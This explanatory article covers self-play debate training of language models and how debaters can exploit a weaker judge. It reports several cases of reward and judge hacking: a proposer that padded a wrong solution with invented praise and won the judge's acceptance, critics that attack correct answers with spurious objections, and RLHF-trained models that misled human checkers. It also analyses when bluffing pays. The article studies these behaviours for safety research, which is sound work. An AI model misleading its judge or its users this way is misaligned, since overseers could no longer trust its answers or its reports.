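# Self-play training of language models in debate games, and how debaters learn to exploit the judge

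## What is a debate game, and how can it train a language model?

A debate game is a contest in which two AI models argue before a judge, and one player's gain is the other's loss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. The judge, who may be a person or a model, reads the arguments and gives a verdict. This verdict serves as the reward, and training adjusts the debaters to make the winning arguments more likely next time. Both debaters are usually copies of one language model under different instructions, so the model learns by playing against itself, a method known as self-play. If sound arguments beat unsound ones, this training should improve the model's answers, but the debaters may instead learn to persuade the judge with arguments that are not sound.

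### One debate from start to finish

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes several debates from its training runs at Google DeepMind. One of the shorter debates is about this competition problem: Suppose y = ¾x and x^y = y^x. The sum x + y is a fraction r/s in lowest terms. What is r + s?

The proposer, the player that gives an answer and defends it, took logarithms and found x = 256/81 and y = 64/27. These add up to 448/81, so it answered 529, which is correct. The critic, the player that earns reward when the judge rejects the answer, then urged the judge to look closely at a derivative in the proposer's working. It named no mistake, and there was none. The derivative did not matter anyway, since the answer follows from the algebra alone. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct. The judge, a smaller model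 that had to respond in fewer than fifty words and without reasoning privately first, ruled for the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues turn such a verdict into a reward by asking the judge eight times. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes it wins, and the critic receives 1 − r. If the proposer wins six votes, for example, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The proposer's rebuttal earns the same r as its solution, and both players can lose points for breaking rules on format or length. The two rewards sum to one, but subtracting a half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing which strategies are best.

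The training doesn't use an answer key. Kenton and colleagues use the ground truth, meaning the known correct answers, only to measure how well the training is going.

### The 2018 proposal

In the original version, the judge is a person. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything about the two places, because the agents have already narrowed the debate to the point that decides the choice. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice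 watching two strong Go players, who couldn't rate a single move but can count the score at the end. The game depends on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

The proposal is to train a model through debate, though "AI debate" can also mean having two finished models argue about a question when someone needs an answer and letting a reader decide between them. That use doesn't change the models. Irving and colleagues want the debates to shape the model, and they note that once training is over, it is enough to stop after the opening answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, likewise keep only the proposer's first response and discard the critic and all later turns. They want a model that answers well without help, and they use debate only to make the training signal more accurate.

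Experiments with models that haven't been trained to debate can miss weaknesses in the judge that such training would expose. These models keep the arguing habits they got from earlier training. In debate training, a model plays many games before the same judge, which strengthens every habit that wins votes.

Language models could not hold a serious argument in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested their idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the game, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. A search procedure chose the moves, so no debater learned anything here either. The result shows that an honest player can have the advantage with a limited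 judge in a very simple game, but it does not show that training on arguments makes a model honest. Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* restated the proposal, called the digit results promising, and asked whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Who chooses the answer

Researchers have since built the game in several ways, and the design determines what training can improve. In some experiments, the researchers assign the sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts. Each question had two possible answers, and as Kenton and colleagues describe the set-up, a debater had an even chance of being assigned the wrong one. Because the debaters do not choose their answers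 in such a game, training can improve only their arguments, and the measure of success is whether the judge chooses the right side more often. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single debater argues to the judge unopposed.

Irving and colleagues let each debater pick its own answer, and the two may pick the same one. One of their section headings is "No one is forced to lie", and they counted this as a safety feature because they did not want to train a player to deceive. They acknowledge that their digit experiment broke this rule in order to see whether honesty would win. In practice, two copies of one model will often agree, which leaves them little to argue about.

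Kenton and colleagues avoid that by having a critic argue against a single proposed answer. This form suits tasks where the answer is a proof, a program or a report, with no short list of alternatives to choose from, and it lets training improve the answer itself. However, when the proposer is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they say that a lying critic is still playing its part correctly, since only the proposer's first answer is used. This is reasonable as long as the lies do not distort the rewards from which the proposer learns. The critic also has an advantage because it reads the solution before attacking it, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. The rebuttal in the example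 about r + s gives the proposer a second turn for this reason.

### Why the judge is weaker than the debaters

Debate is meant for a time when AI systems know or understand more than the people who oversee them. Researchers have to imitate that gap with the systems they have now, because a judge that could reliably solve the problems alone would have little use for a debate. Irving and colleagues did this by hiding information from the judge, which saw only a few pixels of a digit while the players saw all of it. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

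Kenton and colleagues use a real difference in ability between the debaters and the judge. The debaters are copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is frozen (training never updates it). On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the mathematics problems in the validation set, which is held back from training. The debating model starts slightly below that level but has more room to improve, and it peaks at about 77% when trained directly on the correct answers.

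A weaker model may not be a good stand-in for a human judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters have similar architectures and learned from similar data, and that a person facing a far more capable system might fail in quite different ways. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a later, theoretical version of the game in which the debaters learn by self-play to predict what a human would say, and human raters answer only the limited number of questions that the judge needs answered. Brown-Cohen and Kenton instead expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. They expect this because a single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and no person can grade that much text quickly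 enough. If they are right, the experiment resembles the real plan fairly closely, because the real judge would also be a weaker model.

### Rewards and how models exploit them

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The source of the reward matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer against the ground truth. This works for much of mathematics and some programming, and Kenton and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model's judgment supplies the reward, which extends the method to tasks that no program can check. A debate game with a model as judge is RLAIF with an opponent added.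 Without the opponent, it becomes the field's single-player baseline, which has only a proposer and a judge.

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the intended task. It is called judge hacking when the errors are the judge's. In a transcript from late in Kenton and colleagues' single-player training, the proposer works on a problem in which a boss drops letters 1 to 9 one by one on a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter, and letter 8 is done before lunch. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 must arrive after letter 8 and be typed first in the afternoon, so it counted only the 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of letters left from 1 to 7. But letter 9 might already be finished, or might arrive halfway through the afternoon. With k old letters left on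 the pile, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which brings the true total to 704. The proposer filled its solution with praise from imaginary readers, including a critic who "can't find flaws" and a judge who finds the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument step by step and accepted it.

People can be exploited in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward approximates human approval. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on reading questions and programming problems, then gave people three minutes to check each reading answer and ten to check each program. After training, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, and the reading answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often depending on the reward used. Correctness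 hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions with one reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. Nobody had told the models to deceive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The time limits were tight and no opponent pointed out errors, so the study demonstrates the problem debate is meant to solve but doesn't test whether debate solves it.

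### Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy

Two measures track what happens during debate training. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct. Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the ground truth, so it counts both correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. If p is the proposer accuracy, a the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then

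judge accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

Proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls. In an invented example, the proposer is right 60% of the time at first, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (a) and 20% of wrong ones (f), so the judge's accuracy is 86%. Then the critic learns to attack everything in alarming language, and the judge accepts only 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the proposer has meanwhile improved to 75%, judge accuracy has dropped to 67.5%. The proposer could keep improving because the judge was still much more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Training favours correct answers as long as a is higher than f, and that gap can survive a good deal of judge hacking by the critic. If the gap closes, correct answers no longer earn more reward than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues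 (2026) in which proposer accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge through spurious critiques.

Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer without checking it is also right 90% of the time. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. They count a fall in this coefficient during training as reward hacking.

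Proposer accuracy matters most because only the proposer's first answer is used in deployment. But both measures need ground truth, which is mostly missing from the tasks for which people want debate. A developer training a model on such a task could not see when proposer accuracy peaked, and so would not know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues therefore care more about whether accuracy stays high as training continues than about its peak.

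## How does self-play turn debates into a training signal?

A debate contains several speeches but yields only one verdict. To learn from it, a training algorithm has to estimate how much each speech contributed and then make the better speeches more likely. In the published methods, the model writes alternative speeches, each resulting debate runs to its end, and the algorithm checks which alternatives led to higher scores from the judge. The methods differ in how they set up this comparison and in how much a narrow win counts.

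### Learning from pairs of texts

RLHF usually learns from comparisons in two stages. A separate reward model learns to predict which of two texts people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well on it. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, the reference model, because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to what it has seen. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one stage is enough. Their method (DPO) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

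P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The next step uses a known result about the penalty. For any reward r, the best model takes the probability of each text under the reference model, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

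r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

where π(y) is the text's probability under the model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two texts answer the same prompt. The language model's own probabilities therefore define a reward, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. With y_w as the preferred text and y_l as the rejected one, training minimises

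loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred text and halved that of the rejected one. The expression inside σ is then 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.69, so the model's implied probability that the preferred text is better is 2/3. Further updates keep raising the preferred text's probability relative to the rejected one's. They give the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

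Ordinary DPO records only which text won. If a judge gives one speech 51% and another 49%, the effect is the same as if it had given them 95% and 5%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael changed the loss so that the margin counts. Their judge reports its confidence in each side, and they first fine-tuned it on human verdicts to make those figures realistic. If two speeches for the same side earn confidences C₀ and C₁, the target preference is

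P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)), with γ = 7.

A lead of two percentage points now gives a target of 0.53, and a lead of 90 points gives 0.998. An infinitely large γ would bring back ordinary DPO. The full loss is

loss = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) − α π(y_w),

where P_θ is the model's implied preference for the speech that earned C₀, computed as in ordinary DPO. The first two terms together are the cross-entropy, which is smallest when P_θ equals P. The last term, with α = 0.005, gives a slight push towards the higher-scoring speech y_w. (The paper prints a plus sign before this term, which would push the other way, but its text describes the aim as raising the probability.)

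### Branching debates

This loss requires pairs of speeches that respond to exactly the same situation. Arnesen and colleagues produce them with "branching rollouts", where a rollout is one complete run of the game. In the first of the game's two turns, both debaters open without seeing the other's speech. In the second, each replies after reading both openings. One debater is the target, and each time it speaks, the model writes two speeches for it instead of one, splitting the debate into two versions. The opponent writes only one speech at each split, and both versions share it.

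Call the target's two openings P and Q. Each leads to two possible replies, so the judge reads four complete debates. Here is an invented set of verdicts:

| Opening | Reply | Judge's confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| P | P1 | 0.7 |
| P | P2 | 0.5 |
| Q | Q1 | 0.4 |
| Q | Q2 | 0.2 |

An opening's score is the average over the debates that contain it, so P scores 0.6 and Q scores 0.3. The difference of 0.3 gives a target preference of σ(7 × 0.3) = σ(2.1), or about 0.89. Each reply occurs in only one debate, so its score is that debate's confidence. P1 scores 0.2 higher than P2, and Q1 scores 0.2 higher than Q2, so both pairs have a target of σ(7 × 0.2) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Comparing P2 with Q1 would not be meaningful because they continue different debates. The round therefore yields three pairs. Each question supplies two rounds, one for each side, so 1,252 questions give 1,252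 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs.

With averaging, an opening that sets up a strong reply scores well even if it does little by itself. But two replies are a small sample, so part of P's lead may be luck. Each extra turn in the tree also doubles the number of debates to judge, so a four-turn game would need 16 judged debates to produce 15 pairs.

The softer targets also limit how far each pair can move the model. With the β of 0.5 that Arnesen and colleagues used, a target of 0.89 for P over Q is met when the ratio of P's probability to Q's is about 67 times the reference model's ratio. Raising the ratio further increases the cross-entropy loss, whereas in ordinary DPO it always reduces the loss.

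Arnesen and colleagues also tried rewarding debaters based on the logarithm or the log-odds of the judge's confidence. The logarithm rewards a rise from 10% to 20% as much as one from 40% to 80%, while the log-odds rewards a rise from 50% to 90% as much as one from 90% to about 98.8%. After one round of training, the log-odds version won 71% of its debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO, and the logarithm version won 67%. Against the version trained on the plain confidence, they won only 42% and 41%, so the researchers chose the plain confidence as the reward. These win rates measure only how often each model persuaded the judge.

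The model first learned to debate by imitating transcripts from human debaters and GPT-4. It then went through two rounds of self-play. In the first, it played itself to produce a set of pairs and trained on them. In the second, the improved model played itself to produce 7,512 more pairs, and training restarted from the imitation stage on both sets together. Because the opponent improved only once between rounds of play, the model had less opportunity to find a judge's weak points by trial and error than it would with methods that play new debates before every update.

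### Policy gradients and separate averages for each role

At every training step, policy-gradient methods have the current model play a batch of new debates. Each speech receives an advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, usually an average reward. The update makes speeches with positive advantages more likely and speeches with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains that subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

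In a debate, one average for everybody works badly. Suppose the model plays four debates on a question that suits the proposer:

| Debate | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward | Advantages with one shared average (proposer, critic) | Advantages with an average per role (proposer, critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.4, −0.4 | +0.15, −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.2, −0.2 | −0.05, +0.05 |
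| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.3, −0.3 | +0.05, −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.1, −0.1 | −0.15, +0.15 |

The shared average is 0.5 because the two rewards in each debate sum to one. Subtracting it gives every solution a positive advantage and every critique a negative one, regardless of quality. These constant offsets would cancel out over a very large number of samples, but a training step has only a few. Subtracting each role's own average instead, 0.75 for the proposer and 0.25 for the critic, leaves only the differences among solutions and among critiques. The critique in debate 4 then has a positive advantage.

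Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, analysed the same problem for teams of models that work together. If role k has mean reward μ_k and variance σ_k², while all the roles together have mean μ and variance σ², then a shared GRPO average multiplies the typical squared size of that role's updates by roughly

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ².

When a role's rewards lie far from the overall average, this factor can become large and training can become unstable. Using a separate average and standard deviation for each role sets the factor to 1. This raised average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 5.6 percentage points on mathematics tasks and 15.2 points on search tasks.

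This result does not carry over directly to a debate with one speech per player, because the two roles' rewards mirror each other and the factor is always exactly 1. In the table, it is (0.0125 + 0.0625)/0.075 = 1. The updates are no larger than they should be, but only a sixth of their squared size (0.0125 out of 0.075) comes from differences between speeches in the same role. The rest comes from the constant gap between the roles, so separate averages help in a debate mainly by removing noise.

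In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, and each role in each game had its own running average of past rewards. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The rules of these games determine the winner, so there was no judge to fool, but the roles conflicted in the same way as in a debate.

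Wells and colleagues trained a model on debates about mathematics, averaging rewards separately for each role. In each step, the model debated 64 questions eight times each. For every question, they calculated the proposer's advantage in each debate by subtracting the mean of the eight proposer rewards from the reward in that debate, and did the same for the critic. Because each question has its own averages, a solution does not get a high advantage just because its question is easy. If one player wins all eight debates on a question outright, every advantage is zero and neither player learns from that question.

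Some noise remains because the eight critiques for a question attack eight different solutions, some right and some wrong. A careless critique of an obviously wrong solution may get a higher reward than a careful critique of a correct one.

### Branching at one random turn

Kenton and colleagues avoid this with a method they call "prefix-then-diverge", which makes the critiques compete over the same solution. For each question, the algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random. The model plays the earlier turns once, as a fixed prefix, and then writes several independent responses at the chosen turn. It continues each response to the end of its own debate, sampling every later turn once, and the judge then votes. Training updates the model only on the responses at the chosen turn.

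Suppose the algorithm picks the critic's turn. The proposer's solution stays fixed, and the model writes four critiques of it. The judge votes eight times on each resulting debate, and the proposer wins 6, 7, 3 and 8 of the votes. If the proposer's reward r is its share of the votes and the critic's is 1 − r, the critiques earn 0.25, 0.125, 0.625 and 0. Google DeepMind has not published the algorithm that converts these rewards into updates. If it subtracts the group's mean of 0.25, the advantages are 0, −0.125, +0.375 and −0.25, and the third critique becomes more likely. Because all four critiques attacked the same solution, its quality cannot explain the difference in their rewards.

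The method resembles the branching tree that Arnesen and colleagues used, but it branches at only one turn per game. A longer debate therefore requires more text, but the judge doesn't have to score more endings. However, each game trains only one turn. In a debate with a solution and a critique, about half of the training batch consists of solutions. Adding a rebuttal reduces that to a third, even though the solution is the only part anyone will use after training.

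Asking the judge eight times makes the reward less noisy. If the judge is equally likely to rule either way, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of eight independent votes has one of about 0.18. But the extra votes only reduce random error in the judge's rulings. If flattery makes the judge accept a wrong answer 90% of the time, averaging eight votes estimates that rate more precisely, which gives the proposer a clearer signal that flattery works. The extra votes also don't remove the randomness of later turns, because each solution still meets only one critique, which may be strong or weak by chance.

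### What the training costs

Debates use a lot of text. In one version of the game that Wells and colleagues used for training, a debate consists of the proposer's private reasoning and solution, the critic's private reasoning and criticism, the proposer's reply, and the critic's final response. Each of these six texts can be up to 768 tokens long. They estimated that a debate involves reading about 10,000 tokens, writing about 4,500 and training on about 8,000. At the prices they paid for a model with 30 billion parameters, a step of 512 debates cost about $2.50, and a run of 100 steps about $250. Trying four set-ups three times each would cost about $3,000. Much of this cost comes from the group averages, which require eight debates per question instead of one. A single-player baseline would need only the first two of the six texts.

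Kenton and colleagues do not quantify the extra resources debate requires, but they explain why it took longer than single-player training to reach its best accuracy. Only half of each batch trained the solutions, and they had to cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable. They also mention more complicated software. But their main result was that accuracy held up for longer when the proposer had an opponent.

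### One set of weights for both players

All of these debaters are copies of one model, so every update to one player also changes the other. Sharing one model saves memory. Kenton and colleagues train all of the model's weights and note that two separate models would double the memory needed. Sharing also provides an opponent of matching strength without extra work, since the opponent improves whenever the model does.

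The memory saving matters less when researchers train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. In *Agon* (2026), which trains two competing policies, the second player needs only one extra adapter of about ten million weights, roughly 2% of the base model. *Agon* uses two policies because equally strong players with different blind spots may catch each other's mistakes. A critic that is an exact copy of the proposer could miss the same errors. Separate adapters may not solve this, because both start from the same base model with only a little random noise between them, and any useful difference has to develop during training.

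Two roles trained in the same adapter can also interfere with each other. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares one shared adapter with two separate ones for a model that searches for information and then writes an answer. The shared adapter did slightly better early on, perhaps because training on each role also helped the other. Later the separate adapters overtook it, and their lead kept growing.

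Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, found one reason for slow learning with shared weights. Their models worked in teams, with some roles writing solutions and another deciding the final answer. The deciding role wrote much shorter texts, and the algorithm averaged the loss over the tokens of each text. The short texts therefore had a disproportionate effect on the combined update, and the roles that wrote solutions learned slowly. After the researchers corrected this imbalance, the shared policy learned as fast as separate ones and reached the same peak. Like the separate policies, it then declined. They ran each set-up only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

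The players in both studies cooperate, so they are imperfect guides to debate. The imbalance could well occur in debate too, since Kenton and colleagues limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words but don't limit the length of solutions. But their players also reason privately at length, which may offset this, and the details of their algorithm are not public. Opponents may interfere with each other more than teammates do, because the critic is trained to find fault with correct solutions while the proposer is trained to write them. The two share weights, so the critic's training still affects the proposer even if developers discard the critic's speeches afterward.

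### Why a steady win rate can hide learning

In self-play, the win rate doesn't reliably show whether the debaters are improving. It stays flat if the proposer and the critic improve at the same pace, because each cancels the other's progress, but it also stays flat if both have stopped learning. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, a rising reward means that the model is getting better at earning it.

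A self-play model can improve a lot while only narrowly beating recent versions of itself, because small advantages can accumulate. Liu and colleagues' model, playing its own version from 16 steps earlier, won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. If a model won 51.5% of such games throughout those 384 steps, and the gains added up as they do in chess ratings, it would beat the original model about 81% of the time. Training a model by the same method on all three games raised its average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that it was learning to exploit one opponent, although the rise looks more like progress than the self-play win rates do.

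Matches between checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from different points in training, can separate these cases. The following win rates for the proposer are invented:

| | Early proposer | Late proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 60% | 75% |
| Late critic | 45% | 60% |

Ordinary self-play only pairs the early proposer with the early critic and the late proposer with the late critic, and the proposer wins 60% of the time in both pairings. Matching early players against late ones shows that both have improved. The late proposer wins 75% of the time against the early critic, while the early proposer wins only 45% against the late critic. If neither player had learned anything, all four win rates would be about 60%.

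Kenton and colleagues played such matches between checkpoints 5% of the training run apart. Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics improved against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently. Proposer accuracy on the validation problems levelled off at around the same point as proposer win rates, which supports the idea that learning had largely stopped.

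Players can also cycle through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each new strategy beats the last but the third loses to the first. Matches between neighbouring checkpoints would then seem to show steady progress. The early gains could have come from such a cycle, although the rise in accuracy makes that unlikely. Later in the run, checkpoints stopped improving even on their immediate predecessors, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

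A tournament between all the checkpoints is more informative because it includes matches between distant ones. Arnesen and colleagues ran one and gave the models chess-style ratings. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. From the ratings, they calculated that the model from the imitation stage would win 31% of debates against an average checkpoint, while the fully trained model would win 67%.

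A developer could run such matches on tasks that have no answer key. The results would show whether the debaters were still getting better at persuading the judge, but a debater's rating would rise whether it had learned to argue well or had found a new way to mislead the judge.

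## When does winning reward the truth, and when does it reward misleading the judge?

Debate training improves a model's answers only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as something to test, since it may hold for some judges and questions but not others.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

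One of their examples is counting primes. In a small version, a debater claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The rules require it to give separate counts for 1 to 8 and for 9 to 16. These have to add up to seven, so at least one must be false. If it answers 4 and 3, the opponent challenges the second half, where the only primes are 11 and 13. The debater then splits its 3 into 1 (for 9 to 12) and 2 (for 13 to 16), and the opponent challenges the second group again. After two more splits, the debater has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. Doubling the range adds just one more split, so even a claim about an enormous range can be reduced to a claim about one number in a few steps.

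For this to work, the judge must be able to settle the final step. Irving and colleagues worry that people may not be able to do so on harder questions, partly because of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether you already agree with its conclusion. The opponent must also know which half of the count is false. If one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute, which is why Irving and colleagues want two copies of the same model. Finally, training has to find and keep this kind of play. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of older versions can sometimes prevent this.

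Some questions favour the liar even when the judge and debaters reason perfectly. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a debate in which every argument reveals one true fact and the judge hears at most N facts from each side. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, an honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on more than N, the debate can end in the worst possible error. Suppose the question is whether all forty valves in a plant are closed, and they are. The honest debater has to show the judge all forty to prove it, and the liar can simply avoid mentioning them.

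A real judge could ask the liar which valve is open and then check that valve. The model leaves out such commitments, which Kovařík and Carey think may be critical to debate's success. The digit experiment from 2018 supports their view. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

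### What the proposer earns by being right

In the game between a proposer and a critic, the central claim becomes a condition on the judge's verdicts. As before, a is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, but f is now the chance that it accepts the most convincing wrong answer the proposer can write. Being right pays only if

a > f.

The wrong answers most convincing to the judge matter more than typical ones because training reinforces whatever scores highest. If a judge rejects nine out of ten ordinary mistakes, the proposer can still learn to make the kind the judge accepts.

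The acceptance rates in this table are invented:

| Situation | Correct answers accepted (a) | Best wrong answers accepted (f) | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 95% | −5 points |
| Critic finds real flaws | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| Critic attacks everything | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Critic attacks everything, and the judge can't tell the difference | 30% | 30% | 0 |

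Without a critic, a polished error wins slightly more often than the truth, so training leads away from correct answers. A sound critic reverses this by lowering the win rate of wrong answers by 45 percentage points and that of correct answers by only 10, since the judge sometimes believes a mistaken objection. A critic who attacks everything makes the judge reject 70% of correct answers, but correct answers still win more often than wrong ones. Learning would be slower, because it takes about 150 verdicts on each kind of answer to tell a 30% win rate from 20% with a margin of two standard errors, compared with about 18 to tell 80% from 50%, the rates with a sound critic. If both rates are 30%, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

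Ranking these situations by judge accuracy can put them in the wrong order. If three quarters of the proposer's answers are correct and the rest are polished errors, the judge is right 69% of the time with no critic and only 42.5% of the time with the critic who attacks everything, even though only the second situation rewards the truth.

The condition also assumes that the proposer has the right answer. On a hard problem, it must choose between an honest attempt, which may fail, and a bluff. Suppose the critic is sound and the judge accepts 20% of unpolished mistakes. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p then has an expected reward of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), compared with 0.5 for a bluff. The attempt has the higher expected reward only if p is above one half, so a debate can reward truth on problems the model usually solves but still reward bluffing on harder ones.

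A debater that expects to lose also has a reason to bluff. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large and risky fight because only winning counts. Suppose an honest argument has a 20% chance of winning, while a bold lie has a 30% chance and is otherwise exposed. The lie is the better choice if the judge only names a winner. But if the judge gives each debater a score from −1 to 1, a narrow honest defeat might score −0.2 and an exposed lie −1, which would make honesty the better choice. Irving and colleagues suggest using such scores, though the judge must then provide more information.

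### Measuring the gap

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) turns the same condition into a measure called the agent score difference. It is log a − log f, where a is the judge's confidence in the true answer after an agent argues for it, and f is its confidence in the false answer after an agent argues for that. If a is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The logarithm makes the measure depend on the ratio of a to f. The sound critic in the table scores 0.47 and the one who attacks everything scores 0.41, although a − f, which matters when the reward is a share of votes, is three times as large for the sound critic.

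A judge that believes whatever it hears has an agent score difference of zero, however accurate it looks. It can look very accurate when the debater chooses which answer to defend. Given that choice on grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time.

In a small trial with 100 of these problems and GPT-4o mini as judge, models were told to argue for either the true or the false answer. Debate gave the truth a larger advantage than any format in which one model argued unopposed. A single one-sided argument did no better than no argument at all, and consultancy, in which the judge could also question the speaker, did worse. More persuasive debaters increased the truth's advantage in debate but not in consultancy. No model was trained on the verdicts, and lies told on instruction may be less convincing than those models would learn through training.

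### Assigned and chosen sides

If half the debaters are assigned the wrong answer, researchers can compare how often each side wins and so measure the gap between winning and being right. Irving and colleagues assigned one player to lie, hoping to show that honesty beats every available lie. If it does, a player that is free to choose and plays well enough should choose honesty. But a debater with an assigned answer can't make that choice, and it spends half its debates practising deception.

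Random assignment also makes consultancy look weak. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with the consultant than with two debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out that this baseline is easy to beat, since half of these judges hear only the case for the wrong answer. That study also let models choose their side. Judges accepted the model's choice less often when an opponent argued back than when the model spoke alone. This helps if the opponent mainly turns judges against wrong choices, but not if it lowers their trust in right and wrong choices alike.

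Even a model that can choose which side to argue may not choose honestly, because it will pick the side it expects to win, which may be the one the judge already favours.

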